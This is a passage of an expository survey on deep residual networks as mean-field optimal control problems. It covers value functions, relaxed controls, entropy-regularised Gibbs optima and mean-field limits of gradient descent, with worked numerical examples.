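With a feedback control, the HJB equation is ∂u/∂t = ½(∂u/∂x)² with u(1, x) = x²/2. Its solution is

u(t, x) = x² / (2(2 − t)),

since both sides of the equation equal x²/(2(2 − t)²). The best velocity is −∂u/∂x = −x/(2 − t). An input that starts at +1 follows the path 1 − t/2, so it moves at the constant speed ½ and stops at ½. It pays 0.125 for the movement and 0.125 for the remaining loss. The average cost is therefore 0.25, which is also u(0, 1). Noise would add ν ln(2 − t) to u and ν ln 2 to the cost, but the best velocity at each state would stay the same.

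If each layer has only a shared bias b_t, every input moves at velocity b_t. As in the small network of the previous section, the two inputs need opposite shifts and their adjoints cancel. The best bias is zero at every depth, and the cost stays at 0.5.

A shared weight, with velocity w_t x, does better because it moves the two inputs in opposite directions. Setting w_t = −1/(2 − t) gives the same velocity as the feedback control, so the cost is again 0.25. The weight starts at −0.5 and reaches −1 at the output.

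In practice the penalty usually falls on the weights. Suppose that the running cost is ½w_t² instead. The final states are ±exp(∫w_t dt), so the loss depends only on the integral of the weights, and a constant w gives that integral at the lowest penalty. It remains to minimise

½ e^{2w} + ½ w²,

which requires w = −e^{2w}, or w ≈ −0.426. The inputs stop at about ±0.653 and the cost is about 0.304.

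| Velocity | Running cost | Best control | Final states | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of t and x | ½ velocity² | −x/(2 − t) | ±0.5 | 0.25 |
| b_t | ½ velocity² | b_t = 0 | ±1 | 0.5 |
| w_t x | ½ velocity² | w_t = −1/(2 − t) | ±0.5 | 0.25 |
| w_t x | ½ w_t² | w_t ≈ −0.426 | ±0.653 | 0.304 |

The last row uses a different cost from the others, so 0.304 and 0.25 are not directly comparable. The network in the last row would have a cost of about 0.274 if its velocity were penalized, and the network above it would have a cost of 0.375 if its weights were penalized.

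In the last row u is not a value function. The linear backward equation gives

u(t, x) = ½x² e^{2w(1−t)} + ½w²(1 − t),

so an input at 3 would cost about 2.01. A weight chosen for inputs at ±3 would be about −1.07 and would bring the cost down to 1.10. The optimality condition, w + 𝔼[x ∂u/∂x] = 0, does hold at every depth for the inputs ±1, because 𝔼[x ∂u/∂x] equals e^{2w} at all of them.

The example shows that the coupled system describes a network with shared weights under two conditions. First, the layers must be able to represent the field −∇u at every depth. The shared weight can do so because the optimal field is linear in x, but the shared bias cannot. A network that fails this condition has a cost at least as high as the optimal feedback control's, because the feedback problem also allows the network's velocity field. Second, the regulariser must penalise movement. A weight penalty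 ignores how far the inputs travel, so it favours different solutions. If the inputs lay at ±10, the velocity penalty would again stop them halfway, at ±5. With the weight penalty, the optimal weight would be w ≈ −1.96, which would bring the inputs to about ±1.4, because the same weight moves a distant input much further without increasing the penalty.

### A value function for the whole data distribution

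A network with shared weights does have an HJB equation, but its state is much larger. Since one θ_t has to suit all the inputs, the lowest remaining cost depends on where all of them are. E and colleagues therefore define a value function V(t, μ), where μ is the joint distribution of states and targets at depth t. Their argument starts from the dynamic programming principle: whatever distribution an optimal network has produced at some depth, the remaining layers must be optimal for that distribution. Applied over a very thin layer, the principle gives

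∂V/∂t + min_θ ∫ [ ∂_μV(t, μ)(x, y)·f(x, θ) + L(x, θ) ] dμ(x, y) = 0,  V(T, μ) = ∫ Φ(x, y) dμ(x, y).

The derivative ∂_μV(t, μ)(x, y) is a vector that measures how fast V changes when the mass at (x, y) moves in each direction. E and colleagues define it with a method that Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in lectures at the Collège de France. They treat V as a function of a random variable with distribution μ and differentiate with respect to that variable.

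The minimum stands outside the integral, whereas the HJB equation for feedback control takes a separate minimum at every state. The shared bias gives a case that one can solve by hand. Let a be the mean of the states and s² their variance. Then

V(t, μ) = s²/2 + a² / (2(2 − t)).

A bias moves the mean a but cannot change the variance s². The slope ∂_μV is x − a + a/(2 − t), which averages to a/(2 − t), so the best bias is −a/(2 − t). Substituting these shows that V satisfies the equation. A feedback control would achieve (s² + a²)/(2(2 − t)), which is lower than V whenever s is not zero and t < 1. For the inputs ±1, where a = 0 and s = 1, the cost from t = 0 is 0.5 with a bias and 0.25 with feedback.

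The bias −a/(2 − t) is a different kind of feedback control because it depends on the whole distribution and is the same for every input. E and colleagues contrast such a policy with ordinary training, which produces fixed weights that do not respond to later inputs. For example, a network trained on ±1 has zero bias. If its inputs were later 0 and 2, with the target still 0, the policy would shift both to the left by ½, and the objective would be 0.75, compared with 1 for the fixed network.

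The equation needs a broader notion of solution because value functions often have kinks. One example has a single input at 0, the velocity as control, half its square as running cost, T = 1, and the loss (x² − 1)², which is minimized at both −1 and +1. Moving to about +0.87 or about −0.87 costs 0.4375, while staying put costs 1. As a function of the starting point, the value function V therefore has a peak at 0, where its slope jumps from +0.87 to −0.87. The theory of viscosity solutions handles such points using smooth test functions. Where a test function touches V from above, its time derivative plus the minimum in the HJB equation, computed with its spatial derivatives, must be at least zero. Where a test function touches V from below, the same quantity must be at most zero.

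E and colleagues prove that their value function is the unique viscosity solution. They assume that f, L and Φ are bounded, and Lipschitz in the state with constants that do not depend on the weights. As stated, these assumptions exclude a squared loss unless it is capped far from the data.

They also remark that, if a single θ always attains the minimum, the uniqueness of V implies a unique optimal weight curve. This implication holds only where V is differentiable. In the example with two good answers, a single velocity always attains the minimum, but the input at 0 still has two optimal paths. Similarly, Daudin and Delarue's minimisation has a single solution, but they do not expect a unique optimum from every starting distribution.

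The drawback of the HJB equation is having to solve it over the entire space of distributions. Restricting it to finite training sets does not help much. A set of 1,000 images with 784 pixels each is a state of 784,000 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each number would have 10^784,000 points. E and colleagues do not expect anyone to solve the equation this way for a non-trivial learning problem. They see more hope in solving it near the path that starts at μ_0. The resulting policy should also suit nearby distributions, which might help with transfer learning (the reuse of a network on related data) or with learning from a single example.

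Pontryagin's principle avoids the problem by following a single path. In an informal calculation, E and colleagues show that the equations for the states and adjoints are the characteristics of the HJB equation, the curves along which a partial differential equation reduces to ordinary ones. Up to sign, the adjoint of an input is the slope ∂_μV at the input's current position. Backpropagation can therefore compute the slope of the remaining cost along one path without computing V anywhere else. This slope equals the slope of V only if the weights are optimal.

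### From N samples to the limit

A real training set has N samples, so its value function depends on N positions. Liao, Mészáros and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence analysis of controlled particle systems arising in deep learning*, study what happens to this function as N grows. Each state in their model is a single number, all samples share one control θ(t), and the velocity may depend on the distribution of the samples, as in batch normalisation. One source of noise shakes all the samples together, unlike the independent noise in the residual network above. If μ_N is the distribution of the N samples, the value function V_N(t, x_1, …, x_N) formally satisfies

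∂V_N/∂t + (σ²/2) Σ_{i,j} ∂²V_N/∂x_i∂x_j + min_θ { (λ/2)θ² + Σ_i f(t, θ, x_i, μ_N) ∂V_N/∂x_i + (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(x_i) } = 0,

V_N(T, x_1, …, x_N) = (1/N) Σ_i g(x_i),

where ℓ is a running cost on the state and λ sets the penalty on the weights. The double sum is the effect of the shared noise. Independent noise would leave only the terms with i = j.

Adding this noise to the shared-bias network, with λ = 1 and ℓ = 0, gives

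V_N = s²/2 + a²/(2(2 − t)) + (σ²/2) ln(2 − t),

where a and s² are now the mean and variance of the N samples. The formula is the same for every N. This is a special case of a result by Liao and colleagues, who show that V_N and the best control are functions of the distribution, evaluated at μ_N. If these functions are Lipschitz, a sample close to the population in Wasserstein distance has nearly the same optimal cost and nearly the same optimal weights as the population.

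The hard part is proving the Lipschitz property with constants that do not grow with N. In the example, ∂V_N/∂x_i is (1/N)[x_i − a + a/(2 − t)], with the factor 1/N because moving one sample changes the average by only 1/N as much. The second derivatives are of size 1/N when i = j and 1/N² otherwise. Liao and colleagues prove bounds of the same sizes for their general model when the time horizon is short. For longer horizons they need extra convexity assumptions on the costs and the dynamics, under which every eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives is at most of order 1/N. They then obtain convergence rates for the lowest cost and the optimal weights for both short and longer horizons.

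Unlike the results of E and colleagues, these results allow the samples to interact and the control to react to noise. They also apply to the optimum itself, whereas E and colleagues' sampling theorem compares stationary points. The assumptions still exclude common layers. The velocity must have bounded derivatives with respect to the weight, the state and the distribution, which rules out even a layer as simple as θx, whose derivative with respect to θ is x. Liao and colleagues derive the limiting HJB equation on distributions only formally. They expect that they could prove V satisfies it in the ordinary sense by bounding third derivatives, but did not pursue this because of the technical burden.

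### Weights as a vector field

Ganaba avoids the restriction of shared weights by defining θ(t, x) as a vector field, with a separate value at every state. In his model, f is also linear. The coupled system then applies in full, but the model lacks the weight matrices and nonlinear activations of an ordinary residual network.

He reformulates the system to remove the HJB equation. Noise spreads a density in the same way as an extra velocity −ν∇log m, which points from high density to low density, so he first adds this term to the velocity. The Fokker-Planck equation then becomes a continuity equation, and the running cost gains terms that depend on ∇log m. Next, he takes the time derivative of the optimality condition and uses the other two equations to eliminate u.

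Without noise, with f = θ and the running cost ½|θ|², this calculation is short. The control is θ = −∇u, and the gradient of the HJB equation gives

∂θ/∂t + (θ·∇)θ = 0.

This is the equation of a fluid without pressure, in which every particle keeps its velocity, so the inputs in the first row of the table move at constant speed. With noise, the density exerts an additional force, and the equations resemble those of a compressible fluid. Ganaba proposes that the weights of a deep residual network satisfy an equation of this family. This holds for his vector fields, but not for every network with shared weights. For example, in the last row of the table, the velocity is wx with constant w, and the left side of the pressureless fluid equation is w²x ≈ 0.18x instead of zero.

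Although both remaining equations run forward in depth, the system is no easier to solve than one with a backward equation. Solving the fluid equation forward requires the velocity at the input layer, but the loss fixes the velocity at the output. In the example, the output condition θ(1, x) = −x implies that the velocity at the input is −x/2.

Ganaba solves the problem on a grid in depth and state space. He discretises the Lagrangian instead of the differential equations and looks for a stationary point of the resulting sum. The discrete equations then keep a counterpart of the continuous equations' multisymplectic structure, which is a geometric conservation law. The numerical solution also follows a slightly altered continuous system, whose extra terms shrink with the squares of the grid spacings. He uses this system to derive conditions on the number of layers and of nodes per layer under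 which small numerical errors stay bounded. The main assumption here is that the velocity has zero divergence, so the flow neither compresses nor expands the population. The velocity −x/(2 − t) in the example violates this assumption because it pulls all inputs towards 0. A divergence-free flow also cannot change the highest value of a density, so in general it cannot turn a normal density into an arbitrary target density.

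Ganaba tested the scheme on two small problems. One was density matching in the plane, starting from a standard normal distribution. The targets were shapes such as two crescents on a ring of radius 2 and a band that follows a sine wave. The cost was the mismatch between the final density and the target plus half the average squared velocity. He used T = 1, 16 steps in depth and a 32 × 32 grid, and solved the discrete equations with a Newton-type method. The field has two components at each grid point and step, or 32,768 numbers in total. He shows contour plots of the density after one step, after seven steps and at the end, next to the target. He reports no numerical error and no comparison with another method, so the plots show that the scheme can produce such shapes but not how accurate or efficient it is.

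The other test generated images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel pictures. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct images, reduced each picture to a code of two numbers. Autoencoders that generate new images usually include a training penalty that forces the codes to follow a simple distribution, which makes the reconstructions somewhat worse. Ganaba left out this penalty and used his control problem to transport points between a normal distribution and the actual distribution of the codes. He then moved a square lattice of points through the resulting flow and decoded each point into a picture. He again presented the result as an image, a sheet of generated digits, without a quality score or a baseline.

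Neither test involves a network with shared weights or a classification task. In the digit experiment, the autoencoder handles the 784 pixels, so the control problem has only two dimensions. A ten-dimensional state would need about 10^15 points at every depth on a grid with the same resolution.

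## A distribution of weights at every layer

In the last two sections the control at each depth was a single weight vector, but a real layer usually contains many neurons that do the same kind of work with different weights. If a layer has n neurons, neuron j has weights a_j, and the layer averages their outputs, a residual network computes

x_{l+1} = x_l + Δt · (1/n) Σ_j φ(x_l, a_j).

A standard neuron is φ(x, a) = u tanh(w·x + b) with a = (u, w, b). The inner weights w and the bias b determine how strongly the neuron responds to x, and the outer weights u set the direction in which it moves the state. The order of the neurons makes no difference to the sum. All that matters is what share of them has weights near each value. With infinitely many neurons this share becomes a probability distribution ν_t, and with infinitely many layers the network becomes a Mean ODE:

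dx_t/dt = ∫ φ(x_t, a) dν_t(a).

The control is now the whole curve of distributions ν_t, which control theorists call a relaxed control. It is still shared, because every input passes through the same ν_t. The earlier model is the case in which ν_t puts all its mass on one weight vector. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, note that convolutional and attention layers have the same form, with channels or attention heads in place of neurons. Normalisation layers do not have this form.

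### What averaging gains

Two neurons u tanh(wx) with weights (u, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute tanh(x), but a neuron with the average of their weights, (0, 0), outputs zero. A layer in which half of the neurons have the first pair of weights and half have the second still computes tanh(x). In general, the velocity field of a mixture of two distributions ν and ν′ is the same mixture of their velocity fields, so the velocity is linear in ν even when it is nonlinear in the weights.

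Relaxation also helps when the original problem has no best solution. Suppose the state x starts at 0, each layer can only choose the velocity +1 or −1, and the running cost is x². A network that switches direction after every 1/n of depth keeps x within 1/n of zero, so its cost approaches zero as n grows, but no choice of weights makes the cost exactly zero. A distribution with half its mass on +1 and half on −1 at every layer does, because its average velocity is zero. Hu, Kazeykina and Ren (2019), in *Mean-field Langevin System, Optimal Control and Deep Neural Networks*, note that the infimum of the cost in the relaxed problem is never higher than in the original and that, under mild conditions, the two are equal. As in the example, thin layers that alternate quickly can approximate one wide layer.

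Isobe and Okumura (2023), in *Variational formulations of ODE-Net as a mean-field optimal control problem*, show that a best weight curve exists without relaxation if the layer is linear in its weights, with velocity θf(x) for some fixed Lipschitz function f. Their objective includes a penalty on |θ|², which keeps any sequence of ever better weight curves bounded. This penalty can be arbitrarily weak, whereas Bonnet and colleagues needed a strong one. The result covers the layers W tanh(x) and W ReLU(x), but not A·ReLU(Bx), where both matrices are trainable. For such layers, Isobe and Okumura optimise over the velocity field itself, as in the feedback problem of the previous section, and again prove that a minimiser exists. They do not expect it to be unique in general.

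### Why the problem stays non-convex

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a single average over neurons, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in ν. This argument fails with several layers, because each layer acts on the outputs of earlier layers. A later section covers gradient descent in networks with one hidden layer.

Suppose the state of a network of depth 1 has three coordinates. The first stays at the input value, 1, and the other two start at 0. During the first half of the depth, the second coordinate grows at a rate of α times the first. During the second half, the third grows at a rate of β times the second, so it ends at αβ/4. If its target is 1, both α = β = 2 and α = β = −2 solve the problem exactly. An equal mixture of these solutions at every depth has an average α and an average β of zero, so the output is 0. The loss is therefore zero at both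 solutions but positive at their equal mixture, so it is not convex in the distribution of weights.

The loss in a deep network is therefore generally non-convex in ν even when it is convex in the output. Hu and colleagues prove convergence to the unique optimum for a convex version of their problem, but that version requires a velocity that does not depend on the state. In a simple case, the best distribution is the same at every depth, and the network reduces to a wide network with one hidden layer. Hu and colleagues state that deep networks cannot meet all the requirements.

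### An entropy penalty and the distribution it produces

Jabir, Šiška and Szpruch (2019), in *Mean-Field Neural ODEs via Relaxed Optimal Control*, add a penalty that keeps the weights spread out. Without any further running cost, their objective is

J(ν) = 𝔼 Φ(x_T, y) + ε ∫_0^T KL(ν_t | γ) dt,  KL(ν | γ) = ∫ log( ν(a)/γ(a) ) ν(a) da.

Here γ is a fixed reference distribution over weights, such as a normal distribution, and ε > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The relative entropy KL is zero if ν equals γ, grows as the two move apart, and is infinite if ν puts positive mass on any single point. Hu and colleagues use a weight penalty λ|a|² together with an entropy that has no reference distribution, which is equivalent to the KL penalty with a normal γ of variance ε/(2λ) in each coordinate.

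For any ν, a forward pass gives the states x_t and a backward pass gives the adjoints:

dp_t/dt = −∫ ∇_xφ(x_t, a)ᵀ p_t dν_t(a),  p_T = −∇_xΦ(x_T, y).

These are the equations of Pontryagin's principle with an average over neurons added. Now define the averaged Hamiltonian of a single neuron,

H_t(a) = 𝔼[ p_t · φ(x_t, a) ],

where the average runs over the data. If H_t(a) is large, then adding some neurons with weights a at depth t lowers the loss quickly. Jabir and colleagues prove a version of Pontryagin's principle for this problem. At an optimum, and with the states and adjoints held fixed, ν_t must maximise ∫ H_t dν − ε KL(ν | γ) at almost every depth. The maximiser is

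ν*_t(a) = γ(a) exp( H_t(a)/ε ) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the constant that makes the total mass equal to 1. One line of algebra proves it. For every ν,

∫ H_t dν − ε KL(ν | γ) = ε log Z_t − ε KL(ν | ν*_t),

and the last term is smallest when ν = ν*_t. Physicists call a distribution of this exponential form a Gibbs distribution. A small ε concentrates the neurons where the averaged Hamiltonian is highest, as in the original form of Pontryagin's principle. A large ε leaves them close to γ.

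Jabir and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference γ is the prior, the distribution of weights assumed before seeing the data. The exponential factor acts as the evidence, and ν*_t is the posterior. On this view, the aim of training is to sample from the right distribution, and two networks whose weights are different samples from it are equally good. The analogy is imperfect because the evidence in ordinary Bayesian inference does not depend on the posterior. Here, H_t depends on the states and adjoints, which depend on ν* at every depth, so ν* appears on both sides of the formula. A Bayesian posterior also sharpens as data accumulate, but H_t is an average over the data, so the sharpness of ν*_t depends on ε instead.

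One can solve the previous section's example with inputs ±1 by hand if each neuron contributes the velocity wx. Let γ be the standard normal distribution. Among distributions with mean m, the one with the smallest relative entropy with respect to γ is γ shifted to mean m, and its relative entropy is m²/2. With ε = 1 the problem is therefore the same as the one in the last row of the earlier table. The Gibbs formula gives a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean satisfies m = −e^{2m}/ε. For ε = 1 this gives the earlier solution, m = −0.426. For ε = 0.1 the mean is about −1.10 and the inputs end at ±0.33 instead of ±0.65, but the variance of the weights is still 1.

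### One Fokker-Planck equation for each depth

The Gibbs formula describes the optimum but does not explain how training could reach it. Consider gradient descent with a little random noise. At each step, a neuron at depth t moves uphill on H_t, the penalty pulls it towards the likely region of γ, and noise shakes it:

a ← a + η [ ∇H_t(a) − ε ∇U(a) ] + √(2εη) ξ.

Here η is the step size, ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and U = −log γ. The term ε∇U is ordinary weight decay if γ is normal. As the steps shrink and the number of neurons grows, the distribution at depth t and training time s obeys

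∂ν_{s,t}/∂s + div_a( ν_{s,t} ∇[H_{s,t} − εU] ) − ε Δ_a ν_{s,t} = 0.

This is a Fokker-Planck equation in training time. There is one for every depth t, and each describes how a distribution of neurons, instead of inputs, changes. The equations for different depths interact only through H. At each instant of training, all the distributions together determine a forward pass and a backward pass, which determine H at every depth, and H determines how each distribution changes. Hu and colleagues call this a system of mean-field Langevin equations, after a classical model of a particle subject to a force and random noise. They observe that the simplest numerical scheme for it is noisy gradient descent on a deep residual network whose layers average their neurons.

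The example with inputs ±1 shows the coupling. Let m_{s,t} be the mean weight at depth t and set ε = 1. At every depth the slope of H is −exp(2∫m), where the integral runs over all depths, so the mean obeys

dm_{s,t}/ds = −exp( 2 ∫_0^1 m_{s,r} dr ) − m_{s,t}.

The change in each layer's mean weight depends only on that mean weight and on the total over all layers. The total is the same at every depth, so the difference between any two layers' mean weights shrinks like e^{−s}, and both tend to −0.426.

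Along the flow, the objective falls at the rate

dJ/ds = −∫_0^T ∫ |∇[ H_{s,t} − εU − ε log ν_{s,t} ]|² dν_{s,t} dt.

The right side is zero only if the expression in the square brackets does not vary with a, which is the Gibbs condition. The objective with the entropy penalty has to fall, but Jabir and colleagues note that the loss itself may rise along the way because the noise introduces a bias.

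This flow is steepest descent with respect to a distance between networks, computed by squaring the Wasserstein distance between their neuron distributions at each depth, summing over depths and taking the square root. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes this distance as comparing neurons only at the same depth, with no mass moving between layers. Barboni and colleagues contrast it with a proposal by Lu and colleagues to use the ordinary Wasserstein distance over depth and weights together. Under that distance, neurons could move between layers, which does not happen in practice.

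The noise is the less realistic part of the model, since ordinary gradient descent adds none. Jabir and colleagues treat it as a model of the randomness from small batches and from dropout, which trains a random subset of the weights at each step. The model's noise is independent for every neuron and equally strong in all directions, whereas one unusual batch disturbs all the neurons at once.

### When strong regularisation makes the optimum unique

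Because J is not convex, the flow could stop at a Gibbs distribution that is not optimal. Jabir and colleagues exclude this when the penalty is strong. Let κ be the smallest curvature of U, so that a narrow γ has a large κ. Let M be a Lipschitz constant for the gradient ∇H_t as both the neuron's weights and the distributions ν vary. If

εκ > 2M,

there is exactly one optimal ν*, and the flow approaches it exponentially fast from any starting distribution with finite variance.

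Such a condition comes from comparing two training runs that start from different weights but receive the same noise, which cancels from the difference between them. The reference distribution pulls the runs together at a rate of at least εκ. The loss can push them apart at a rate of about M because the neurons' own weights differ, and by about M again because the two networks have different states and adjoints. If the pull is stronger than these two effects combined, the runs converge to each other.

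Hu and colleagues' similar result allows H to have several peaks but requires either strong noise or a short depth T. The noise has to overcome a quantity containing the factor K²(1 + K)e^{2KT}, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the network and the loss. For T = 1, this factor is about 15 when K = 1 and about 14,500 when K = 3. Such conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example with inputs ±1, the optimum is unique for every ε > 0.

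For strong regularisation Jabir and colleagues also bound the effect of finite resources. They compare the population loss of a network after training time s with that of the optimal ν*. The expected square of the difference is at most

c ( e^{−λs} + 1/N + 1/n + η ),

with N examples, n neurons per layer, largest step size η, and positive constants c and λ. This leaves out the error from using a finite number of layers. The rate in N does not depend on the dimension of the data, unlike Bonnet and colleagues' bound, which could shrink as slowly as N^{−1/d}. The improvement comes from using more smoothness of the loss as a function of the distribution than the Lipschitz property alone. But the bound compares the trained network with ν*, and a strong penalty can hold ν* so close to γ that it fits the data badly. Jabir and colleagues themselves describe a large ε as a strong prior.

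Hu and colleagues argue that a network can still fit the data well under their condition. They shrink the depth T in proportion to the noise ε, divide the final state by T to get the output, and feed the data into every layer. The error then becomes small as the noise and the weight penalty go to zero. But their proof compares the optimum with networks whose neurons ignore the state, which are wide networks with one hidden layer, so it gives no evidence that depth helps.

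The smoothness conditions also exclude the standard neuron u tanh(w·x + b) because no single Lipschitz constant works for all weights, the same problem as in the theorems of E and colleagues. Hu and colleagues avoid this by passing u and w through a bounded function. The conditions exclude ReLU neurons too, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

### Uniqueness without a minimum penalty

Daudin and Delarue use an objective of the same form, with γ proportional to e^{−ℓ}, but allow any ε > 0, not only large ε. They study how often the optimum fails to be unique, rather than requiring uniqueness for every data distribution.

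In the previous section's example, a single input at 0 could move to −1 or +1 equally well, so there were two optimal paths. If the input starts slightly to the right of 0, only the path to the right is optimal. The two paths also separate immediately, and once the input has moved a little way along one of them, turning back is not optimal. Daudin and Delarue prove that ties of this sort are fragile.

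Their theorem concerns pairs consisting of a starting depth t_0 and a distribution of inputs and targets with a finite third moment. For an open and dense set of these pairs, the problem on the remaining depth has exactly one minimiser, and it is stable. "Open" means that a pair in the set stays in it after any sufficiently small change. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change to the starting depth, the data or both can bring any pair into the set. A minimiser ν* is stable if the second derivative of J there is positive in every direction in which ν* can be perturbed.

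An open dense set can still have small measure. For example, open intervals with total length less than 0.01 can cover all the fractions between 0 and 1, and their union is open and dense in that range. The theorem therefore does not imply that a random data set has a unique optimum with high probability, and it gives no way to check whether a particular data set has one.

The proof requires the neurons to have a property that Daudin and Delarue call discriminating. A neuron φ is discriminating if, for random vectors X and Z, Z must average to zero given X whenever 𝔼[φ(X, a)·Z] = 0 for every a. So if the adjoint has a nonzero average given the state, its expected product with the neuron's output is nonzero for some a. Standard neurons with tanh or the logistic function have this property because sums of them can approximate any continuous function that vanishes far from the origin.

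Take an optimal path from t_0, and suppose that the problem starting at a later depth t_1 on this path has two different optimal solutions. Joining each of them to the first part of the path gives an optimal solution from t_0. The two joined solutions have the same weight distribution at t_0, so by the Gibbs formula they have the same H there for every neuron. The discriminating property then implies that their adjoints, averaged over the inputs at each state, also agree at t_0. Since the states and the averaged adjoints now have known starting values, one can solve forward through the layers, and the two solutions coincide all the way to the output, contradicting the assumption that they differ. An optimal path can therefore branch only at its starting point, so moving a small distance along it leads to a problem with a unique optimum, which proves density. The proof needs the entropy penalty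 because it gives the Gibbs formula, which recovers H from the weight distribution.

### What the local inequality implies for gradient descent

Daudin and Delarue's second theorem concerns the slope of J near such an optimum. A function J on ordinary space satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality if, for some c > 0,

|∇J|² ≥ c ( J − J* ),

where J* is its lowest value. The function must be steep wherever it is above its minimum. Under gradient flow J falls at the rate |∇J|², so the excess J − J* shrinks at least as fast as e^{−cs}. The function J = x² satisfies the inequality with c = 4. The function J = x⁴ does not, because its squared slope 16x⁶ is far smaller than x⁴ near zero, and its excess falls only like 1/s². Convexity is not required.

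For the network, the squared slope is the double integral in the formula for dJ/ds. Daudin and Delarue prove that for every compact set of good pairs there are positive numbers r and c such that the inequality holds for all ν with

∫ KL(ν_t | ν*_t) dt ≤ r²,

where the integral runs over the remaining depth. If the states and adjoints stayed fixed, the inequality would follow from a known property of Gibbs distributions, the log-Sobolev inequality. They do change with ν, and stability takes care of this. If the inequality failed arbitrarily close to ν*, the failures would single out a direction in which the second derivative of J is zero, and a stable minimiser has no such direction. The entropy penalty alone would not be enough. Daudin and Delarue cite examples by Monmarché and Reygner of objectives with an entropy penalty whose minimisers do not satisfy any such inequality.

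Gradient flow that starts close enough to ν* should then stay close and reduce the excess exponentially. Daudin and Delarue call this a conjecture and only sketch the argument, which relies on there being no other stationary point near ν*. The conjecture applies to the continuous flow, and they doubt that their proof can be adapted directly to a network with finitely many layers.

An ordinary training run starts from random weights drawn without knowledge of ν*, and the theorems do not guarantee that such a start lies within the distance r. Both r and c are not explicit and may shrink to zero as ε does. A network with finitely many neurons is also outside the region, because its weight distribution consists of point masses and so has infinite relative entropy. A later section covers whether finite networks approach the limit. The closest to a global result that Daudin and Delarue mention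 is by Gassiat and Suciu, who prove global convergence for a class of related control problems through a different mechanism that depends on very rough initial weights.

The assumptions exclude two common choices. One is ReLU, which is unbounded and has a kink. The other is the plain quadratic penalty with the standard neuron u tanh(w·x + b), because ℓ has to grow at least like |a|⁴ to control the growth of the neuron's output and its derivatives. A penalty such as |a|⁴ + |a|² is allowed. The quadratic penalty would be enough if the layer had no outer weights and computed tanh(Wx + b). The loss may be the ordinary squared error, and the theorems hold whether or not the network can fit the data.

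### Convergence without entropy

Barboni and colleagues study gradient flow without noise or an entropy penalty, which is closer to ordinary training. They prove that the flow is well defined and consistent with the training of finite-width networks. Earlier work by Lu and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues showed that if the weight distributions converge, their limit is a global minimiser. But the distributions may not converge, and Barboni and colleagues point to simple architectures in which gradient flow is known to fail.

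They prove that the flow reaches a global minimiser if the initial network already has a small loss and a finite but sufficiently large number of features (the nonlinear functions of the input that its neurons compute). This proof also uses a local Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, but the inequality comes from the variety of features instead of from entropy. According to Daudin and Delarue, the inequality weakens as the number of training examples grows. The result again describes the last part of training, since a randomly initialised network normally starts with a large loss.

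## Gradient descent as the movement of a population of neurons

In the Mean ODE, gradient descent moves a separate population of neurons at every depth. A network with one hidden layer has only one population, which is much easier to analyse. Such a network averages the outputs of n neurons:

ŷ(x) = (1/n) Σ_j φ(x, a_j).

The network's weights a_j change over training time s, and depth time plays no role. Many authors call it a two-layer network because it has inner and outer weights.

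### From n neurons to a density

Take the loss ½𝔼(y − ŷ(x))². Its slope with respect to the weights of neuron j is −(1/n) 𝔼[(y − ŷ(x)) ∇_aφ(x, a_j)], with the factor 1/n because one neuron supplies only that share of the output. To keep the speed of a neuron independent of n, theorists multiply the step size by n. When the steps are small, neuron j then follows

da_j/ds = −∇Ψ(a_j; ν_s),  Ψ(a; ν) = V(a) + ∫ K(a, a′) dν(a′),

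V(a) = −𝔼[ y φ(x, a) ],  K(a, a′) = 𝔼[ φ(x, a) φ(x, a′) ].

Here ν_s is the distribution of neurons at training time s. V is low for a neuron whose output rises and falls with the correct answer, and K is high for two neurons with similar outputs. Ψ combines V and K and is the derivative of the loss with respect to the population, which is the rate at which the loss changes when a little more of the population moves to a.

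Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, give a short argument for what happens as n grows. The neurons affect one another only through ν_s. If ν_s followed a fixed curve that no single neuron could change, each neuron would move on its own, and neurons with independent random starting weights would stay independent. A large number of independent neurons does have a nearly fixed distribution, so the assumption is at least consistent. The density then obeys

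∂ν_s/∂s − div_a( ν_s ∇Ψ(a; ν_s) ) = 0.

This is the continuity equation with velocity −∇Ψ, and it is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the loss.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent follows this equation as n grows and the step size η shrinks. Araújo and colleagues credit Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, with similar results. Mei and colleagues also bound the error. Up to training time S, the average of a test function over the n neurons differs from its average under ν_s by at most

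C e^{CS} √max(1/n, η) · [ √(D + log(n/η)) + z ]

with probability at least 1 − e^{−z²}, where D is the number of weights per neuron. (The test function must lie between −1 and 1 and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.) The width needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to D, but the bound grows exponentially with training time.

The proof requires neurons with bounded output, which excludes ReLU. It also requires that training never reuse an example, which Mei and colleagues consider nearly true for very large data sets. Each step of their algorithm uses a single random example, but this randomness averages out as η goes to zero, so the limiting equation has no noise term. A diffusion term appears only if the algorithm adds noise of its own.

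The factor 1/n in the network's output is a modelling choice. In the neural tangent kernel limit, another common choice, the weights of a very wide network barely move from their random starting values, so a density equation would have almost no movement to describe.

Deep networks without residual connections are harder to analyse. Each weight connects a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, and Araújo and colleagues found that the weights do not become independent as the layers widen. They had to follow whole paths of weights from input to output, and they froze the weights nearest the input and the output at random values. The Mean ODE avoids this difficulty because each of its neurons takes the whole state as input and adds to the whole state.

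### How well the equation predicts training

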